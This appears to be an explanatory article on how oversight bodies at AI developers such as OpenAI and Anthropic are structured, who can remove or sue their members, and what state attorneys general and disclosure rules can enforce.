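| 5–4 | 5–6 | Yes |
| 6–3 | 6–5 | No |
| 7–2 | 7–4 | No |

The two directors who serve only the Foundation can therefore change the result only if the Group's board is almost evenly divided. A larger majority would lose only if some directors reversed their own decision when they met as the Foundation's board.

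The Safety and Security Committee partly avoids this problem because it can halt a release without a vote of the full board. But The Decoder reported in 2024 that its first members, besides Kolter, were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All three are directors of both organizations. If they still serve alongside Christiano, he and Kolter need at least one of their votes for a majority.

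OpenAI's best defence of the overlap between the two boards is that the Group's charter forbids its directors to consider profit when they decide safety and security questions. On those questions, a director has the same duty on both boards. The overlap also means that most Foundation directors know what the business is planning, which a completely separate charity board might struggle to find out.

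The committee's power depends on which decisions count as safety and security questions. OpenAI has not published its definition or the contract that gives the committee its approval right. A model that can write computer viruses clearly qualifies. A deal to supply the Pentagon, or a plan to train a larger model with fewer safety staff, is less clear. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract. If managers decide what falls within the committee's remit, they can keep a difficult question from the committee by calling it a commercial matter.

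Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave critics another reason to worry when he described the Foundation in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe oversight. But under the memorandum, the Foundation is responsible for supervising the Group's safety work, and the Foundation's chair should be able to explain that role clearly.

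### Do mission directors answer to anyone?

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* (July 2026), the law professor Jesse Fried objects to the whole approach. Fried worries that directors who serve a mission instead of shareholders answer to nobody, and points to the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. Most of the board's members could choose their own successors. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and some American state pension funds sold their Unilever shares in response. The financial cost fell on Unilever's investors, who had no say in who sat on the Ben & Jerry's board.

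The comparison fits how the AI developers choose their overseers. The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their fellow directors, and Anthropic's trustees elect one another. If either group became careless or pursued a strange idea of what benefits humanity, ordinary shareholders could do little about it.

But the later history of Ben & Jerry's suggests the opposite danger. In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company over the independent board's objections. The board sued, and they settled. In late 2025, after Unilever had separated its ice cream division, new rules, including a limit on directors' terms, forced out the board's long-serving chair. The board could embarrass its owner, but the owner controlled the money and the senior managers and eventually got its way.

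OpenAI's Foundation is in a stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's board was, because it appoints every director of the business. Anthropic's trust is in between. It elects a majority of the directors, but the founders run the company day to day and can overrule the trust if the employees agree.

Making mission directors answer to shareholders would not solve the problem they are there to solve. Suppose a release would add $10 billion to a developer's value and cause $15 billion of damage to people who own no shares and cannot recover their losses in court. Shareholders who care only about their returns would vote for it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that Anthropic's structure could protect long-term research from investors' demands, but also leaves important decisions about safety and access to a small group.

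Fried's objection is therefore a good argument for giving someone other than shareholders the power to remove a bad overseer. Two attorneys general can at least ask a court to intervene at OpenAI, but Anthropic's trust has no equivalent supervisor.

### Who can remove them?

Most of these overseers keep their posts only as long as a small group of people wants them to.

| Overseer | Who decides whether they stay |
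|---|---|
| **OpenAI Group director** | The Foundation's board |
| **OpenAI Foundation director** | The other Foundation directors |
| **Anthropic director elected by the trust** | The trustees |
| **Other Anthropic director** | Shareholders, of whom the founders have 50.1% of the votes |
| **Anthropic trustee** | The other trustees, when the one-year term ends |
| **SpaceX director** | Shareholders, of whom Musk has a majority of the votes |
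| **Alphabet director** | Shareholders, of whom Page and Brin have a majority of the votes |

At SpaceX, an outside director who tried to stop a release that Musk wanted could lose their seat for it. OpenAI's Kolter and Anthropic's trustees are safer from the chief executives they oversee, which is the main advantage of both structures.

Managers still have some influence over appointments at Anthropic. KSL reports that the company has used its exemption as a controlled company to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating and governance committee. This gives an executive a formal part in governance work that outsiders usually do alone, though it does not let Amodei choose the trust's directors.

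Shareholders' influence would grow only slowly after the founders left. Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year. If one of the three seats that the trust does not fill came up each year, shareholders would need three annual meetings to replace all three directors. This would help prevent a hostile takeover, but it would also protect a director who performed badly.

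### Can anyone sue them?

People harmed by a model can often sue the company, but they usually have no claim against an outside director who merely failed to prevent its release. Charter protections and minimum shareholding rules, such as SpaceX's 3% requirement, block many shareholder suits.

Even successful claims rarely cost outside directors their own money, because companies normally cover their legal expenses and buy insurance for them. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of listed American companies had paid personally. These included cases from the collapses of Enron and WorldCom, where the insurance was too small to cover the enormous losses.

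There is a reasonable case for this protection. A professor would be unwise to take a part-time post for $140,000 a year if one honest mistake could mean losing the family home. Directors who feared being sued might also block every new model, or resign at the first sign of trouble, when the company most needs them. But with this protection, the threat of a lawsuit gives a lazy overseer little reason to work harder.

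Under the terms that Anthropic's lawyers described in 2023, the company can enforce the trust against its trustees, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The people the trustees oversee can therefore take them to court, but the public, which the trust exists to help, apparently cannot. This right protects the company from trustees who abuse their position, but it is of little use against trustees who never challenge the company, because its managers would have no reason to sue.

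### What can the attorneys general do?

Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Under California's memorandum, members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the state attorney general's office twice a year, and senior managers from the Group every quarter. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major transactions. A state court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

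The required notices mostly concern control of the company. OpenAI must tell California before it agrees to a change in its mission, a takeover, a move out of the state or a material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum does not require notice of a dangerous model or a serious safety incident, so an attorney general might learn about such a problem at the next quarterly meeting or from the news.

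The memorandum also sets no fines, so the usual remedy would be a court order to comply. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to follow its own published safety framework, but that is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

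OpenAI can also influence which promises the state can enforce in this way. It wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain considers this document weaker than the older Preparedness Framework, partly because it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to others. The Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company and requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches certain critical abilities.

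In its September review, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI as potentially in breach of three commitments to the attorneys general: to consider only the mission in safety decisions, to give the Foundation enough resources, and to have a majority of independent directors at the Group. Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and had only public information, so its ratings don't prove a breach, but they show where an investigator should look.

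By the review's count, six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez's and Robin Vince's banks are OpenAI customers, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. Under the memorandum, however, the Group's board decides for itself whether such a tie could compromise a director's judgment. California would need to show that the board had applied this test unreasonably, which is harder than showing that a tie exists.

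### What do they have to disclose?

OpenAI must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first around the end of October 2026 and asked that it cover the committee's role in the Hugging Face case, the resources the committee receives, and each time the committee delayed a model. The memorandum requires none of these details, so OpenAI could satisfy it with a report that describes useful products and charitable grants and mentions oversight only briefly.

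Anthropic has to publish more than before because its shares now trade on an exchange. Each year, it will give investors information about its directors, their pay and their committees. These rules apply to the company, but the trust has no general duty to publish its own reports.

Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to disclose so little. No general rule requires a developer to announce that a trustee objected to a release or that a committee asked for more tests. When the overseer and the managers settle the matter privately, the public may hear about it only if someone later has to testify, as Kolter did.
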